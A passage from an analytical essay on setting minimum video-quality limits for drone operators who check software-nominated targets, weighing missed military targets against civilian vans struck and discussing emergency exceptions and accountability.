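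A command could express its minimum video quality as a Video-NIIRS level, the rating Young and colleagues used to measure compression losses. It would still need a trial to find out how many mistakes operators make at that level.

Without a published figure, a reviewer has to ask the command for its own limits and for the trial behind them.

### Are fixed limits too rigid for combat?

Soldiers under fire may die before a drone can fly closer. A fixed limit also doesn't account for differences between targets. An operator may recognise a tank by its long gun at a distance where the average vehicle is unclear. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, refusing 100 nominations beyond the limit means giving up 90 real targets to protect ten vans.

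The Navy aircrew's results give some support for letting operators set their own limits. The aircrew had no rule about image size, yet gave no answer in 88 percent of the trials with the smallest images. But they were sitting in a quiet room, half of the answers they did give were wrong, and they differed widely in how sure they had to be before answering. A rule would at least make the standard depend less on who is at the screen.

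A poor check also loses many real targets, which partly offsets those lost by waiting for a better picture. At half of V50, if errors were equally likely for both vehicle types, an operator would accept about 54 of the 90 missile vehicles and four of the ten vans. Vans would then make up 7 percent of the strikes, compared with 10 percent if nobody checked, and 36 real targets would escape. At twice V50, the operator would accept 74 missile vehicles and two vans. If there is time, waiting for a better picture can therefore improve the results for both the attacker and the civilians.

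When there is no time, the limit can still determine whether the operator's answer counts as a visual confirmation without forbidding the attack. A commander with troops under fire could act, within the law, on a ground observer's report or a radar match, but would have to name that evidence and take responsibility for relying on it. Commands can also set a lower limit for emergencies in advance, with the expected number of mistakes written beside it. Counting the exceptions would show whether a command was declaring most of its strikes urgent, which would soon leave it with effectively no limit.
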